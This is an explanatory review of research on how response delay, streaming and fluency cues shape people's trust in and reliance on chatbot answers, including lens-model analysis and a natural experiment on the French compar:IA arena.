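# How Response Speed and Fluency Cues Shape Human Trust in AI Answers

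## What it means to trust an AI answer well

A chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a system that developers train on vast amounts of text to generate text. People often ask chatbots about things they do not know. For example, a man who has just started a new heart drug might ask whether he can still drink grapefruit juice. Two seconds later, a paragraph starts to appear, telling him no, because the juice can raise the level of the drug in his blood. He is not a pharmacist and does not look it up, so apart from the claim itself, he has only the way it was delivered to go on. The answer came quickly, appeared word by word, reads smoothly and contains no hedges such as "perhaps".

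Psychologists use the word "cue" for a perceptible feature of an answer, or of its delivery, from which people infer how good the answer is. Liao and Sundar's *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) uses websites to explain why people rely on cues. There is too much online for anyone to examine closely, so people rely heavily on cues that surround the content, including some with no direct link to whether the content deserves trust.

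The man might well also want to know how confident the model is in its answer. A language model gives each possible answer a probability, and the probability of the answer it selects measures its internal confidence. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, point out that chatbots do not usually display this number. Users have to guess it from the wording.

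### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's belief that they can depend on an answer or a system. Reliance is what the person does with the answer, whether accepting it, using it or acting on it. If an AI answer tells a man to throw out his juice, he trusts the answer if he believes it and relies on it if he pours the juice down the sink.

In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) start from Lee and See's 2004 definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Kohn and colleagues call trust "effectively meaningless" where nothing can go wrong. This complicates research on chatbots, since a volunteer who rates trivia answers for a flat fee has very little to lose.

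Trust and reliance usually rise and fall together, but not always. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum et al., 2025) notes that a person may trust a system a good deal and still do the job themselves when a mistake would be serious. Self-confidence also matters: a pharmacist and the man with the heart drug might trust the chatbot equally, but only the man needs it. And people sometimes rely on a system they don't trust because they are short of time or have no alternative.

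It therefore matters whether a study measured trust or reliance. Researchers mostly measure trust by asking people about it and reliance by watching what people do. Kohn and colleagues found thirty ways of measuring trust in automation. The most common was a scale that the researchers had made up themselves, often with a single question such as "how much do you trust this system?" A higher score on such a question does not show that anyone accepted more answers, let alone more correct ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of people deciding with AI advice and similarly concluded that a person can express high trust in a system that merely agrees with them.

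### Accepting the right answers

A reader who must either accept or reject an answer can make two kinds of error. Over-reliance is accepting wrong answers, and its rate is P(accept | wrong), the probability that the reader accepts an answer given that it is wrong. Under-reliance is rejecting right answers, and its rate is P(reject | right). Relying well means keeping both rates low. This is hard because the easy way to lower one rate is to accept more or fewer answers overall, which raises the other.

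Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers and 80 of them are right. Reader A has heard that the chatbot is right 80% of the time, so he accepts 80 answers at random. Reader B also accepts 80, but she can often tell right answers from wrong ones, and her 80 include 76 right answers and 4 wrong ones. Reader C accepts all 100. A decision counts as correct if the reader accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. The table's numbers for Reader A are expected averages.

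| Reader | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (80 at random) | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 68 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| B (80 by judgment) | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 92 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| C (everything) | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80 | 1.00 | 0 |

A and B each accept as many answers as there are right ones, but B makes 24 more correct decisions than A. A also does worse than C, who accepts every answer, because A rejects answers at random, and four out of five of those are right.

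This count treats both mistakes as equally bad, but often one is worse than the other. Let H be the harm from accepting a wrong answer and L the harm from rejecting a right one. Accepting everything does 20H of harm and rejecting everything does 80L, so someone who cannot tell the answers apart should accept them all if H is less than four times L, and otherwise reject them all. B's mistakes do 4H + 4L of harm, which is less than under either policy when H is between a quarter of L and nineteen times L. Being able to tell right answers from wrong ones therefore helps across a very wide range of stakes, but not at every level. If a wrong answer could kill, even B might do better to ask a pharmacist instead of the chatbot.

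So the share of answers people accept, reported in eight of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, cannot show by itself whether people relied on the AI well, since it is 80% for both A and B. Most of the reviewed studies therefore ask people for their own decision first, then show the AI's advice and let them revise. The most informative cases are those where the person and the AI disagree at first, because they show whether people who were wrong switch to correct advice and whether people who were right reject bad advice. Cases of initial agreement are less informative, because a person who accepts advice that matches their own view may not have assessed it at all. But this design needs people who already have a view of their own. For someone like the man with the heart drug, the two plain error rates are the better guide.

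So far the readers have only accepted or rejected. They also have degrees of belief, and these can fit the facts in one respect and fail in another. The calibration gap is the reader's mean belief that the answers are right, minus the share that are right. Say A puts the chance of being right at 80% for every answer, while B gives 95% to each answer she accepts and 20% to each one she rejects. Both average 80%, so both have a gap of zero. A reader who averaged 92% would have a gap of 12 points, and would be trusting too much. Trust is calibrated when its level matches how often the answers are in fact right. (Steyvers and colleagues use "calibration gap" for something else, the difference between how well people's confidence fits the facts and how well the model's internal confidence does.)

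However, a zero average gap can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a reader is 100% sure of half the answers and 60% sure of the rest, but 80% of the answers in each half are correct. Her mean belief is also 80%, so her gap is zero, yet her belief is 20 points off in each half. For this reason, researchers often use the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins by the reader's confidence, take the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the differences, giving more weight to bins with more answers. This reader's expected calibration error is 0.20, while it is still zero for A and B.

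Trusting AI answers well depends on discrimination, how well a person can tell right answers from wrong ones, whatever their average level of trust. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) distinguishes estimating the average error rate from identifying which answers are wrong. The paper applies this distinction to language models' own confidence, but it also applies to people.

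The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. To draw the curve, researchers rank all the answers by how strongly the reader believes them, then choose a cutoff and assume the reader accepts every answer above it. They move the cutoff from the top of the ranking to the bottom, plotting the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted.

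The area is the probability that a reader believes a randomly chosen right answer more than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. It is 1 for perfect discrimination and 0.5 for guessing. Reader A, who believes every answer equally, scores 0.5. Reader B believes the right answer more in 76% of pairs and ties in another 23%, for a score of 0.76 + 0.23/2 = 0.875.

A notice under the chat window saying that "this chatbot makes mistakes" can improve a reader's calibration by lowering trust that was too high. It cannot by itself improve discrimination, because it appears with every answer. A reader needs a cue that differs between right and wrong answers to tell them apart.

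### How an answer reaches the screen

Some differences between AI answers come from how the system works. A language model produces text one token at a time, and each token is a word or piece of a word. Most chatbots stream their answers, showing the tokens as the model produces them, so the reader watches the answer grow.

A chatbot's answer has two kinds of speed. Time to first token, which is often what "response latency" means for a chatbot, is the wait between sending the question and seeing the first piece of the answer. The streaming rate is how fast the rest follows. If the first token takes 2 seconds and the others arrive at 50 a second, a 400-token answer is complete after about 10 seconds. Another system might show nothing for 8 seconds and then finish in 2, which is a different experience for the user even though the total time is the same.

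Much of the wait for an AI answer comes from factors other than how hard the question is. Anthropic's *Reducing latency*, a guide for developers, lists model size, the underlying infrastructure and the complexity of the prompt among the influences on response time. SemiAnalysis' *Time to first token* adds that requests queue when servers are overloaded, even though the computation itself is unchanged. The same question might therefore take one second to answer at dawn and five at noon. Long prompts also take more time to process before any answer can begin.

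Many current models write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before their final answer to break a problem down and try more than one approach. The user may see the trace, a summary of it, or just a sign that the model is "thinking". More reasoning generally means a longer wait, but the first visible word doesn't mean the model has finished working. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* advises developers who want a quicker start to have the model write a short preamble and then continue with deeper reasoning. ChatGPT may also begin a response while the model is still thinking.

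The user and the system both help determine how much reasoning a model does. In late November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* listed five levels: Instant, Medium, High, Extra High and Pro. The levels a person can choose depend on their subscription, and ChatGPT may switch to a different model when they use up an allowance. The programmer Simon Willison's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* quotes OpenAI's November 2025 introduction of GPT-5.1, which described a model that fitted its thinking time to each question and an automatic mode that picked a model for each query. A long wait might therefore reflect a hard question or a setting that the user chose earlier and forgot.

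A company's help bot can respond to a common question with a stored answer, which is ready at once. That answer may be the most reliable one the bot gives if a staff member wrote and checked it, or it may be out of date. Users may not be able to tell that it was stored, because an interface can display it word by word as though a model were composing it.

### Cues, their use and their validity

The cues that matter for unchecked answers fall roughly into three groups: timing, ease of reading and expressed confidence. Timing covers the wait before an answer and the way it then appears. Ease of reading includes both processing fluency, which is how easy something feels to take in, and linguistic fluency, which is how smooth, grammatical and natural the text is. Well-made sentences in pale gray type on a white background are linguistically fluent but hard to read. Expressed confidence is the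 certainty an answer conveys through its words, numbers or voice, such as "I am sure", "about 70% likely" or a firm tone. These groups can overlap, since a voice assistant's pause before a word is a timing cue that may also sound like doubt.

For any of these cues, whether people rely on it and whether they should are separate questions. The psychologist Egon Brunswik built his lens model around that difference. Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026), in *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained*, illustrate the model with a tourist in Manhattan who has to estimate the heights of skyscrapers. The tourist cannot see a height in meters but can count floors and compare a tower with its neighbors, and these cues act as a lens through which to judge the height. Each cue has a *validity*, which is how closely it actually corresponds to height, and a *utilization*, which is how much weight the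 tourist gives it. Brunswik used the term *achievement* for how well the judgments match the true heights overall.

For an AI answer, correctness takes the place of height. Cue validity is then how strongly a cue such as a short wait is associated with the answer being right, and utilization is how much that cue raises the reader's belief that it is right. Readers can rely on a cue more or less than its validity warrants. Schlicker and colleagues, who apply the lens model to AI systems and include the time a system takes among the possible cues, give the example of human-likeness. Developers can make any system seem human regardless of its abilities, so this cue may be unrelated to quality and still strongly influence users. Conversely, the model's internal confidence can be informative, but it cannot help users if it isn't displayed. Even a good cue that is displayed helps only if the reader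 notices it and interprets it correctly.

Later researchers turned the lens into an equation. In its simple form, which assumes that whatever the cues leave unexplained on the two sides is unrelated, it reads:

achievement = G × Rₑ × Rᵢ

Rₑ is how well the cues, taken together and weighted as well as possible, predict the truth. Rᵢ is how consistently the person applies their own weights. G is how closely judgments made with the person's weights would follow judgments made with the best ones. None of the three can exceed 1, so achievement can never be higher than Rₑ, however good the reader's judgment. If the cues on the screen correlate with correctness at only 0.4, a perfectly consistent reader with perfect weights achieves only 0.4, and an equally consistent reader whose G is 0.5 achieves 0.2. Scholten and colleagues object that the equation uses fixed weights for each person, so it cannot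 show how people change them as they learn.

The guide tells the tourist the true height after every guess, so over many buildings the tourist can learn how much weight each cue deserves. The man with the heart drug gets no such feedback. If he avoids the juice and feels fine, he doesn't learn whether the answer was right, let alone whether its two-second wait meant anything. Scholten and colleagues note that people who are new to a setting tend at first to rely on whichever cues stand out, valid or not. Without feedback, they have little basis for changing which cues they use.

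Users bring habits from a lifetime of listening to people who answered quickly or slowly and sounded sure or unsure. But *Probabilistic functionalism as a limiting condition for robustness* stresses that a cue's validity depends on the setting. A colleague who hesitates before answering may well be searching her memory, while a chatbot's delay may come from waiting for a free server.

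## What people infer from how long an answer takes

People draw opposite conclusions from a delay, even when they do not know what caused it. A slow answer can suggest care, but it can also suggest doubt or, if it comes from a machine, a fault. The man with the heart drug, who waited two seconds for an answer about grapefruit juice, could conclude that the question was easy for the chatbot or that the chatbot had barely checked.

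People naturally read delay as doubt because replies in conversation usually come very quickly. In many languages, the typical gap between speakers is only 200 to 300 milliseconds, according to research reviewed in *Investigating the Effects of Response Times in Human-AI Communication on User Perception* (Lavnikevich, 2026). Confirmations come sooner than denials, and once a gap reaches 700 milliseconds, the reply is more likely to be unwelcome, such as a refusal, than welcome. Matzinger and colleagues found in 2023 that people rate speakers who pause for longer as less knowledgeable and less confident, though they sometimes make allowances for non-native speakers, who may just be working out how to phrase the answer. Ziano and Wang found that people also judge slow replies to be less sincere.

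Psychologists use the term "response time as information" for observers' treating the time someone takes as evidence of that person's state of mind. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) describes an experiment by Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro in which two people each find a wallet full of cash and keep it, one deciding quickly and the other slowly. Participants judged the slow one less dishonest. A quick choice suggests certainty and a slow one suggests doubt, which counts in the slow person's favor here because it is doubt about doing something wrong. Doubt about a factual question, such as whether grapefruit juice is safe, is unlikely to make an answer more believable.

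People who take a delay as a sign of care are using the effort heuristic, which is the tendency to judge something as better because it seems to have taken more work. In 2004, Kruger and colleagues showed people two paintings by the same artist. They told one group that the first painting had taken 18 hours and the second 4 hours, and told another group the reverse. Whichever painting had supposedly taken 18 hours got the higher ratings, so the preference cannot have come from the paintings themselves.

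However, Kupor and colleagues found in 2014 that thinking hard about a decision makes others think more highly of it only if the decision is difficult. When it was easy, extra thought generally made the decision look worse, although the difference was not always statistically significant. Ten minutes of thought looks conscientious for a hard diagnosis but odd for a lunch menu. This might reconcile the two readings, if a delay helps when it fits the difficulty people expect and hurts when it doesn't.

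### Slow colleagues and slow algorithms

Efendić and colleagues ran seven studies with 1,928 participants to test whether people judge an algorithm's slow responses the way they judge a person's. In the first two, participants imagined that they were admissions officers predicting how well students would do, or sales officers forecasting demand for products. Some got advice from a colleague and others from an algorithm called StatCast. Each participant read descriptions of six predictions, three made quickly (for instance, "immediately") and three slowly ("after a long pause"), without experiencing the delays. Participants then rated how accurate they thought each prediction was.

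Participants rated a colleague's slow predictions as more accurate than fast ones, but an algorithm's slow predictions as less accurate. Study 3 repeated the sales task with 486 participants, who gave ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. The colleague's predictions averaged 4.85 when slow and 3.34 when fast, a difference of 1.51 points. The algorithm's averaged 4.69 when slow and 4.91 when fast, a difference of only 0.22. Participants rated the fast algorithm much higher than the fast colleague, but the slow colleague slightly higher than the slow algorithm.

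The table shows the effect size in each study that measured perceived accuracy or quality. The measure, Cohen's *dz*, is the average difference between slow and fast ratings divided by the standard deviation of those differences. A plus sign means participants rated the slow predictions higher.

| Study and task | Colleague | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1: student success | +0.25 | −0.11 |
| 2: product sales | +0.15 | −0.14 |
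| 3: product sales | +0.85 | −0.14 |
| 4a: student success | +0.67 | not significant |
| 4b: employee absence | +0.43 | not significant |
| 5: football results | not tested | −0.26 |
| 7: football results | not tested | −0.39 |

The effects for algorithms are small. If the differences follow a bell curve, a *dz* of −0.14 means that about 56 people in 100 rate the slow predictions lower and 44 rate them higher. The +0.85 for colleagues would mean that about 80 in 100 rate the slow ones higher. But the wording of Study 3 probably raised that figure. Participants in Study 3 were asked how accurate the prediction was "given your colleague's delayed response time", which implies that the delay should matter. The effects for colleagues were much smaller in Studies 1 and 2, which did not use the phrase.

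Perceived effort may help explain why the same delay helps a person and hurts an algorithm. In Study 3, participants also reported how much effort they thought had gone into each prediction, and whether predicting sales was easy or difficult. About 81% called it difficult for a human, and 79% called it easy for an algorithm. Participants thought slow predictions had taken more effort in both cases. When they thought a colleague had put in more effort, they also thought the prediction was more accurate, and this accounted for the whole effect of the delay. For the algorithm, perceived effort was unrelated to perceived accuracy.

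That explains why people don't give a slow algorithm credit for apparent effort, but not why they rate its predictions lower than a fast algorithm's. If effort is irrelevant, slow and fast predictions should get the same ratings. Efendić and colleagues acknowledge the gap and suggest that people might take slowness as a sign of a software bug, but they did not test this.

Studies 4a and 4b, with 100 participants each, tested the role of difficulty directly. Participants learned either that there were nine or ten valid pieces of information about a student or employee, which made the prediction easy, or only one or two, which made it very difficult. In both studies, participants rated slow predictions as more accurate when the prediction was difficult. When it was easy, participants in Study 4a rated slow predictions as less accurate, but Study 4b found no significant difference. The evidence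 that delay raises perceived accuracy on hard tasks is therefore more consistent than the evidence that it lowers perceived accuracy on easy ones.

In both studies by Efendić and colleagues, slow human colleagues still gained and slow algorithms still did not, even when people knew how hard the task was. This difference was roughly as large as the one between difficult and easy tasks (*dz* of 0.36 and 0.37, against 0.45 and 0.26), so people seem to care about who or what is slow as well as how hard the job is. Efendić and colleagues nevertheless conclude that delay has a similar effect for humans and algorithms once people know the difficulty, and Lavnikevich goes further, incorrectly writing that the difference between the two disappeared. With only about 50 participants judging each source, the studies had little chance of detecting whether difficulty matters more for one than for the other.

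### Repeated delays and real choices

The effect of an algorithm's slowness can grow with repeated use. In Study 5, Efendić and colleagues showed 236 participants predictions that a real algorithm on the website FiveThirtyEight had made for 12 upcoming football matches. One group read that every prediction had come quickly, and the other read that every prediction had come slowly. The fast group's average rating barely changed, from 4.77 for the first match to 4.74 for the last, while the slow group's fell from 4.33 to 3.96.

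It is unclear what the slow group had learned in between, since the only change was that they had read about a delay eleven more times. The matches had not taken place yet, so participants could not have discovered that slow predictions were worse, and they had no fast predictions to compare them with.

In Study 6, 200 people rated how likely they would be to disregard the algorithm and consult a colleague instead. The average was 3.90 out of 7 after a slow prediction and 3.48 after a fast one. A separate group of 50, who learned nothing about timing, averaged 3.54, close to the fast-prediction average. It seems that a slow prediction somewhat reduces trust in an algorithm but a fast one doesn't increase it, perhaps because people expect speed anyway. However, these ratings measure what people think they would do, not whether they actually rely on the algorithm.

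Study 7 measured reliance by having people choose predictions for small payments. Two hundred people, half from the United Kingdom and half from the United States, saw 12 football predictions with the time each had supposedly taken, about 1 to 3 seconds for fast ones and 11 to 13 for slow ones. They chose three predictions and earned five pence for each that came true. Of the 600 choices, 63.5% went to fast predictions, compared with close to 50% if speed had made no difference. The average participant therefore picked 1.9 fast predictions out of three instead of 1.5.

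Efendić and colleagues assigned the response times at random, so fast predictions were no more likely to be right than slow ones, but people still favored them. The Americans chose fast predictions 67.6% of the time, compared with 59.3% for the British. The Americans also said they knew less about the league, which fits the idea that people rely more on cues when they know less, although the two groups may differ in other ways too.

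In a supplementary study with very similar scenarios, the same team found that people do not always rate an algorithm's slow predictions as less accurate. The team described the source of the predictions as having either average or expert ability. When ability was average, participants rated slow predictions as more accurate, whether they came from an algorithm or a person. When it was expert, delay made no difference.

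### Waiting as time to think

Besides supplying a cue, a delay gives the person waiting some time. Efendić and colleagues' participants did not get that time because they only read about delays. In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) found that slowing an algorithm down can help people judge its accuracy. They argue that a quick response suits a word processor but may not suit an algorithm that advises on something like parole.

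*Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction*, a master's thesis (Park, 2020), describes online and in-person experiments in which people made simple visual judgments with advice from an algorithm. The algorithm was either good or bad at the task and responded either quickly or slowly. When it was slower, people followed the good algorithm more and the bad one "somewhat less". Under-reliance and over-reliance therefore both fell, though over-reliance seems to have fallen less.

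This result differs from a general rise or fall in trust. People cannot use a delay to tell good advice from bad when it comes with both. The effect probably came from what people did while they waited. In interviews, participants said they had used the time to think about the task and to compare their own way of estimating with the algorithm's.

If that explanation is right, Park's results are better evidence about people who can partly judge the advice for themselves than about people who depend on the answer entirely. Someone looking at a picture can form an opinion during the wait and compare the advice with it. The man taking the heart drug could wait a minute and still know nothing about how grapefruit affects the drug.

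### Chatbots, experience and age

Findings on chatbot response times were already inconsistent before large language models. Lavnikevich reviews several of these studies. Moon found in 1999 that a chatbot's messages were more persuasive after a delay of 5 to 10 seconds than after 0 to 1 second or 13 to 18 seconds. Holtgraves and colleagues found in 2007 that people considered a chatbot more reliable when it took 1 second to respond than when it took 10. One study measured persuasiveness and the other perceived reliability, but it is still hard to tell from them whether a chatbot should take ten seconds or one.

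One reason for the conflict may be that people have different expectations. In a laboratory experiment, 202 people asked a chatbot which mobile phone plan would save them money. It responded either almost instantly or after 2.3 seconds on average. Among people who had never used a chatbot, the delay raised social presence, the sense of being in contact with someone human and warm, by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale. Among people who had used one before, it lowered social presence by about 0.5 points. Both groups reported similar social presence with the delayed chatbot, but first-time users reported far less than experienced users with the instant one.

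People new to chatbots may have expected one to reply at the pace of a person, while experienced users had learned that chatbots reply at once. A chatbot that feels warm can still be wrong, and the experiment did not measure whether participants believed its advice more.

Age may matter too. In a 2025 study by Wang and Lo, which Lavnikevich also summarizes, people chatted daily for five days with a virtual companion that replied either within a tenth of a second or after 10 to 60 seconds. Those aged 18 to 23 were more satisfied with instant replies, and those aged 56 to 81 were more comfortable with delayed ones. Older people may also have less experience with chatbots, so it is hard to know how much of the difference is due to age itself. People may well want different things from a companion than from a source of facts.

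### Waiting for a language model

In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) varied how long people waited for a real language model to respond. The 240 American participants all used AI assistants at least once a month. Each did three tasks with the help of GPT-4o, then the default model in the free version of ChatGPT. Some had creative tasks, such as writing a slogan, and others had advisory ones, such as improving a reply to a friend who wanted to become an artist. The first word of each response appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the group, and the rest followed at the same rate for everyone. While they waited, participants saw a pulsing cursor, with no label indicating that the model was thinking.

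After all three tasks, participants rated the responses on seven measures, each from 1 to 7. Thoughtfulness averaged 5.76 in the 2-second group, 6.09 in the 9-second group and 6.11 in the 20-second group. Usefulness averaged 6.19 at 2 seconds and 6.44 at 9 seconds. The other five ratings, which included clarity and understanding of the task, did not change significantly with the wait.

These differences are modest. A third of a point in thoughtfulness is about 0.3 standard deviations. Testing seven ratings also makes it more likely that at least one result is significant by chance. A strict correction would require a *p*-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the wait had no effect, below about 0.007 for each rating. Thoughtfulness is right at that threshold, at 0.007, and usefulness is above it, at 0.028. Usefulness at 20 seconds did not differ significantly from usefulness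 at either 2 or 9 seconds, so the data do not show that it peaks at moderate waits and then falls, as Tan and colleagues' term "sweet spot" implies.

Tan and colleagues excluded 63 people, about a fifth of those otherwise eligible, because their typical wait was more than 20% longer than intended. The rule makes sense, since someone who waited 4 seconds should not count as having waited 2. But it allowed a drift of only 0.4 seconds in the 2-second group and as much as 4 seconds in the 20-second group, so it may have removed different kinds of people from each. The 2-second group in particular may have lost people with poor connections or very long prompts. After these exclusions, random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups are alike.

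The rating closest to this report's subject is trustworthiness, for which participants said how far they agreed with "I trust the information provided by the AI assistant." Group averages ranged from 5.80 to 6.19, and the wait made no significant difference. Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn’t Always Perceived as Better* nevertheless suggested that people who equate slowness with quality "may place undue trust in slower systems". Tan and colleagues raise a similar concern, especially about novices. The concern is reasonable, but their trust ratings do not support it.

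People also did not visibly rely more on slower responses. They copied text from the chatbot and pasted text about as often regardless of the delay. However, this was not a good test of whether delay makes people believe wrong answers, because a slogan is neither right nor wrong and the participants had little to lose.

Participants' written comments included both interpretations of the delays. About 27% of the 2-second group noticed a delay, compared with 66% at 9 seconds and 82% at 20. Of the 140 people who noticed one, 45% said it made little or no difference to them. Another 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, and 14% suspected a technical problem. One person who waited 20 seconds for advice said the delay "made me question if my internet cut off". Such suspicions were most common at the longest wait.

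These regular users did not prefer the 2-second responses, though they would be expected to if they had simply learned to expect instant replies. Perhaps people who have used both the quick and the slower reasoning settings of a chatbot have learned to associate waiting with better answers, even when a particular wait has nothing to do with reasoning.

### Does a delay help when it fits the question?

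If delay helps when it fits the expected difficulty, a long wait for a chatbot's answer should make people believe the answer more when the question is hard and less when it is easy. Lavnikevich describes experiments by Kim and colleagues (2025) that come close to testing this. Participants saw ChatGPT recommend travel destinations after 2 or 8 seconds. They preferred the fast response when it recommended 4 destinations, but speed had no advantage when it recommended 30. This supports half of the prediction, because the longer wait no longer hurt with 30 destinations but didn't help either.

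Gnewuch and colleagues reported a more favorable result in 2018, as Lavnikevich also recounts. People found a customer service chatbot more human-like and more satisfying when its delays grew with the complexity of its messages than when it replied instantly. But because the study compared these delays only with no delay, any delay of similar length might have had the same benefit, whether or not it matched the message's complexity. Testing this would require a third chatbot with the same delays assigned to the wrong messages, such as a long delay before "hello" and a short one before the details of a contract.

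More generally, the idea can explain almost any result after the fact. If people like a slow answer, one can say they expected the question to be hard, and if they dislike it, that they expected it to be easy. In Efendić and colleagues' supplementary result, a slow algorithm of average ability gained from its slowness, which fits the idea if people assume that prediction is hard for a mediocre algorithm. The opposite result would have fitted just as well if people assume that prediction is easy for any algorithm. To avoid this, researchers have to find out how hard people expect a question to be before showing them how long the answer takes. Study 3 did include a question about difficulty, but it covered only sales forecasting in general and offered a choice of two words.

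The phone plan experiment raises another problem for the hypothesis. Newcomers and experienced users reacted in opposite ways to the same delays on the same task, so the question's difficulty cannot explain the difference. Their expectations about chatbot speed might, but then the hypothesis is about expected response time, which depends on more than difficulty.

Lavnikevich tested the prediction most directly, in two experiments for a master's thesis at RWTH Aachen University. Participants put 100 questions to a simulated AI and said whether they believed each answer. Simple questions asked for a fact, such as which planet has the shortest day. Complex ones asked for an explanation, such as why metal feels colder than wood. Participants knew that half of the answers would be wrong. The wrong answers were plausible, such as Saturn instead of Jupiter. Answers came after either 0.4 or 6 seconds.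 The first experiment had 36 participants and showed each answer as text, all at once. The second had 34 different participants and used a synthetic voice. The table shows the percentage of answers that participants believed.

| Experiment and question | 0.4 seconds | 6 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Text, simple | 62.5 | 60.1 |
| Text, complex | 66.9 | 69.4 |
| Voice, simple | 67.0 | 65.4 |
| Voice, complex | 71.7 | 68.7 |

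With text, the longer wait on average lowered belief in simple answers by 2.4 points and raised belief in complex ones by 2.5, both in the predicted direction. The 4.9-point difference between these effects was not statistically significant. The test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to +12 points, so the experiment was too small to distinguish no effect from a fairly large one.

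With voice, the longer wait lowered belief in both kinds of answer, but slightly more for the complex ones, the opposite of what was predicted. The corresponding interval runs from about −6 to +4 points, so a large effect in the predicted direction is unlikely with voice. Lavnikevich suggests that six seconds of silence may feel more like an interruption in speech, because people expect others to take their turn quickly. That is plausible, but the two experiments had different participants, and the difference between their results might be noise.

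Delay may matter only when people have little else to go on. Lavnikevich looked separately at the middle third of answers, which roughly 56% to 76% of participants in the text experiment believed. Among these, the longer wait lowered belief in simple answers from 70.1% to 61.4% and raised belief in complex ones from 64.1% to 69.5%. In the voice experiment, the middle third showed a similar drop for simple answers but no change for complex ones. The pattern is worth testing in a larger study, but the evidence is weak because Lavnikevich looked for it only after the main test had found nothing. A middling belief rate also doesn't show that individual people were unsure, since about two-thirds could be sure an answer is right and the rest sure it is wrong.

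In the text experiment, 56% of participants said that response time had not influenced them at all, and most said they had relied on what they already knew. People do not always know what influences them, but these accounts are consistent with the results. In both experiments, varying the wait changed average belief by no more than 3 points for either kind of question.

Participants' general readiness to believe the answers mattered far more than response time. They accepted 64.7% of the answers in the text experiment and 68.2% in the voice experiment, although they knew that only 50% were right. They could tell right from wrong to some extent, accepting 72.6% of the right answers in text and 74.5% in voice. But they also accepted 56.6% of the wrong answers in text and 61.8% in voice, whether the answers had taken less than half a second or six seconds.

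## Watching an answer being produced

In most of the experiments on delay, people either read about a wait or sat through one with little to look at. Most chatbots stream their answers, so users usually have something to watch. Watching an answer appear might affect people differently from waiting at an empty screen, because the moving text seems to show work being done.

In 2011, Buell and Norton used the term "labor illusion" for people's tendency to value a service more when they can see work going into it, even if the result is the same. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes their experiments, in which some users of simulated travel and dating websites got their results at once. Others got identical results after watching a display of the work in progress, such as a list of the airlines being searched, and they valued the service more. Changing the number of sites searched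 did not affect how much users valued the service.

Buell and Norton also varied the wait from 10 to 60 seconds, with and without the display. At every length, people valued the service more when they saw the display. But they tended to value the service less as the wait grew, even with the display.

A travel site shows an animation before the results arrive. Chatbot users watch the answer itself being written and can start reading and judging it before it is complete, so the labor illusion may not apply to chatbots.

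### An accidental experiment in a French arena

Chen and colleagues tested this with data from compar:IA, a chatbot arena run by the French Ministry of Culture. Visitors send a prompt to two anonymous models, compare the answers side by side, and can vote for one or declare a tie. They learn which models they compared only afterward. The designers of compar:IA had written that faster responses might seem more fluent or reliable.

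In March 2026, the site began storing answers to save money. When a visitor entered a prompt that someone had recently put to the same model, the software chose at random whether to replay a stored answer or stream a fresh one as the model wrote it. The programmers wanted replays to look like streaming, so they split the stored text into about fifteen pieces with a pause of 0.2 seconds after each. But a flaw in the server cut the pauses short. The median replay took 0.3 seconds to appear in full, compared with 4.3 seconds for the median fresh answer.

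An answer's speed is normally tied to its content. Long answers take longer to write, hard questions tend to get long answers, and reasoning models are both slow and strong. Here, for a given model and prompt, chance determined how the site delivered the answer. The site also waited until both models had begun before showing either answer, so visitors saw the two start together. The main difference was that one answer appeared gradually while the other filled its side of the screen almost at once.

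Chen and colleagues used the conversation logs to work out which answers the software could have replayed, because the public data do not record this. They found 11,699 such answers between March 16 and May 18, 2026, of which 65% were replays. For the same model and prompt, replays were only 1.3% longer than fresh answers, and the visitors who got replays were no more experienced with the site than those who got fresh answers. Of all replays in the period, 93% matched an earlier fresh answer word for word. The originals of the other 7% are probably missing from the public data.

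The replays won 22% of the 474 votes that picked a winner between a replay and a fresh answer. Comparing answers to the same prompt, Chen and colleagues estimate that a replay cut an answer's chance of winning such a vote by 25.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval of about 17 to 34 points).

Most conversations ended without a vote, so the effect across all of them was much smaller. When neither answer was a replay, 11.2% of answers won a decisive vote and 11.0% lost one. Replaying an answer lowered its chance of winning by 1.5 percentage points and raised its chance of losing by 2.3. It did not noticeably change how many visitors voted.

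### The same words, judged differently

A model may word its answer differently each time, so the stored answers may have been worse by chance. To rule this out, Chen and colleagues looked at 265 texts that had received decisive votes both when streamed and when replayed. On average, the same text won 57% of its votes when streamed and 29% when replayed.

This comparison holds the words fixed but is not itself random, because the site could replay a text only after showing it fresh. A stored answer might have gone out of date by then, for example if someone had asked for today's date. However, the typical replay came less than an hour after its original, and leaving out prompts about dates and current events only lowered the main estimate from 25.8 to 24.7 points.

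Voters could choose labels to explain their vote. With the text held constant, they were 23 points less likely to label the replayed answer complete, 12 points more likely to label it superficial and 7 points more likely to label it incorrect. In lens model terms, the way a text appeared had no validity as a cue to its correctness, but voters seem to have used it.

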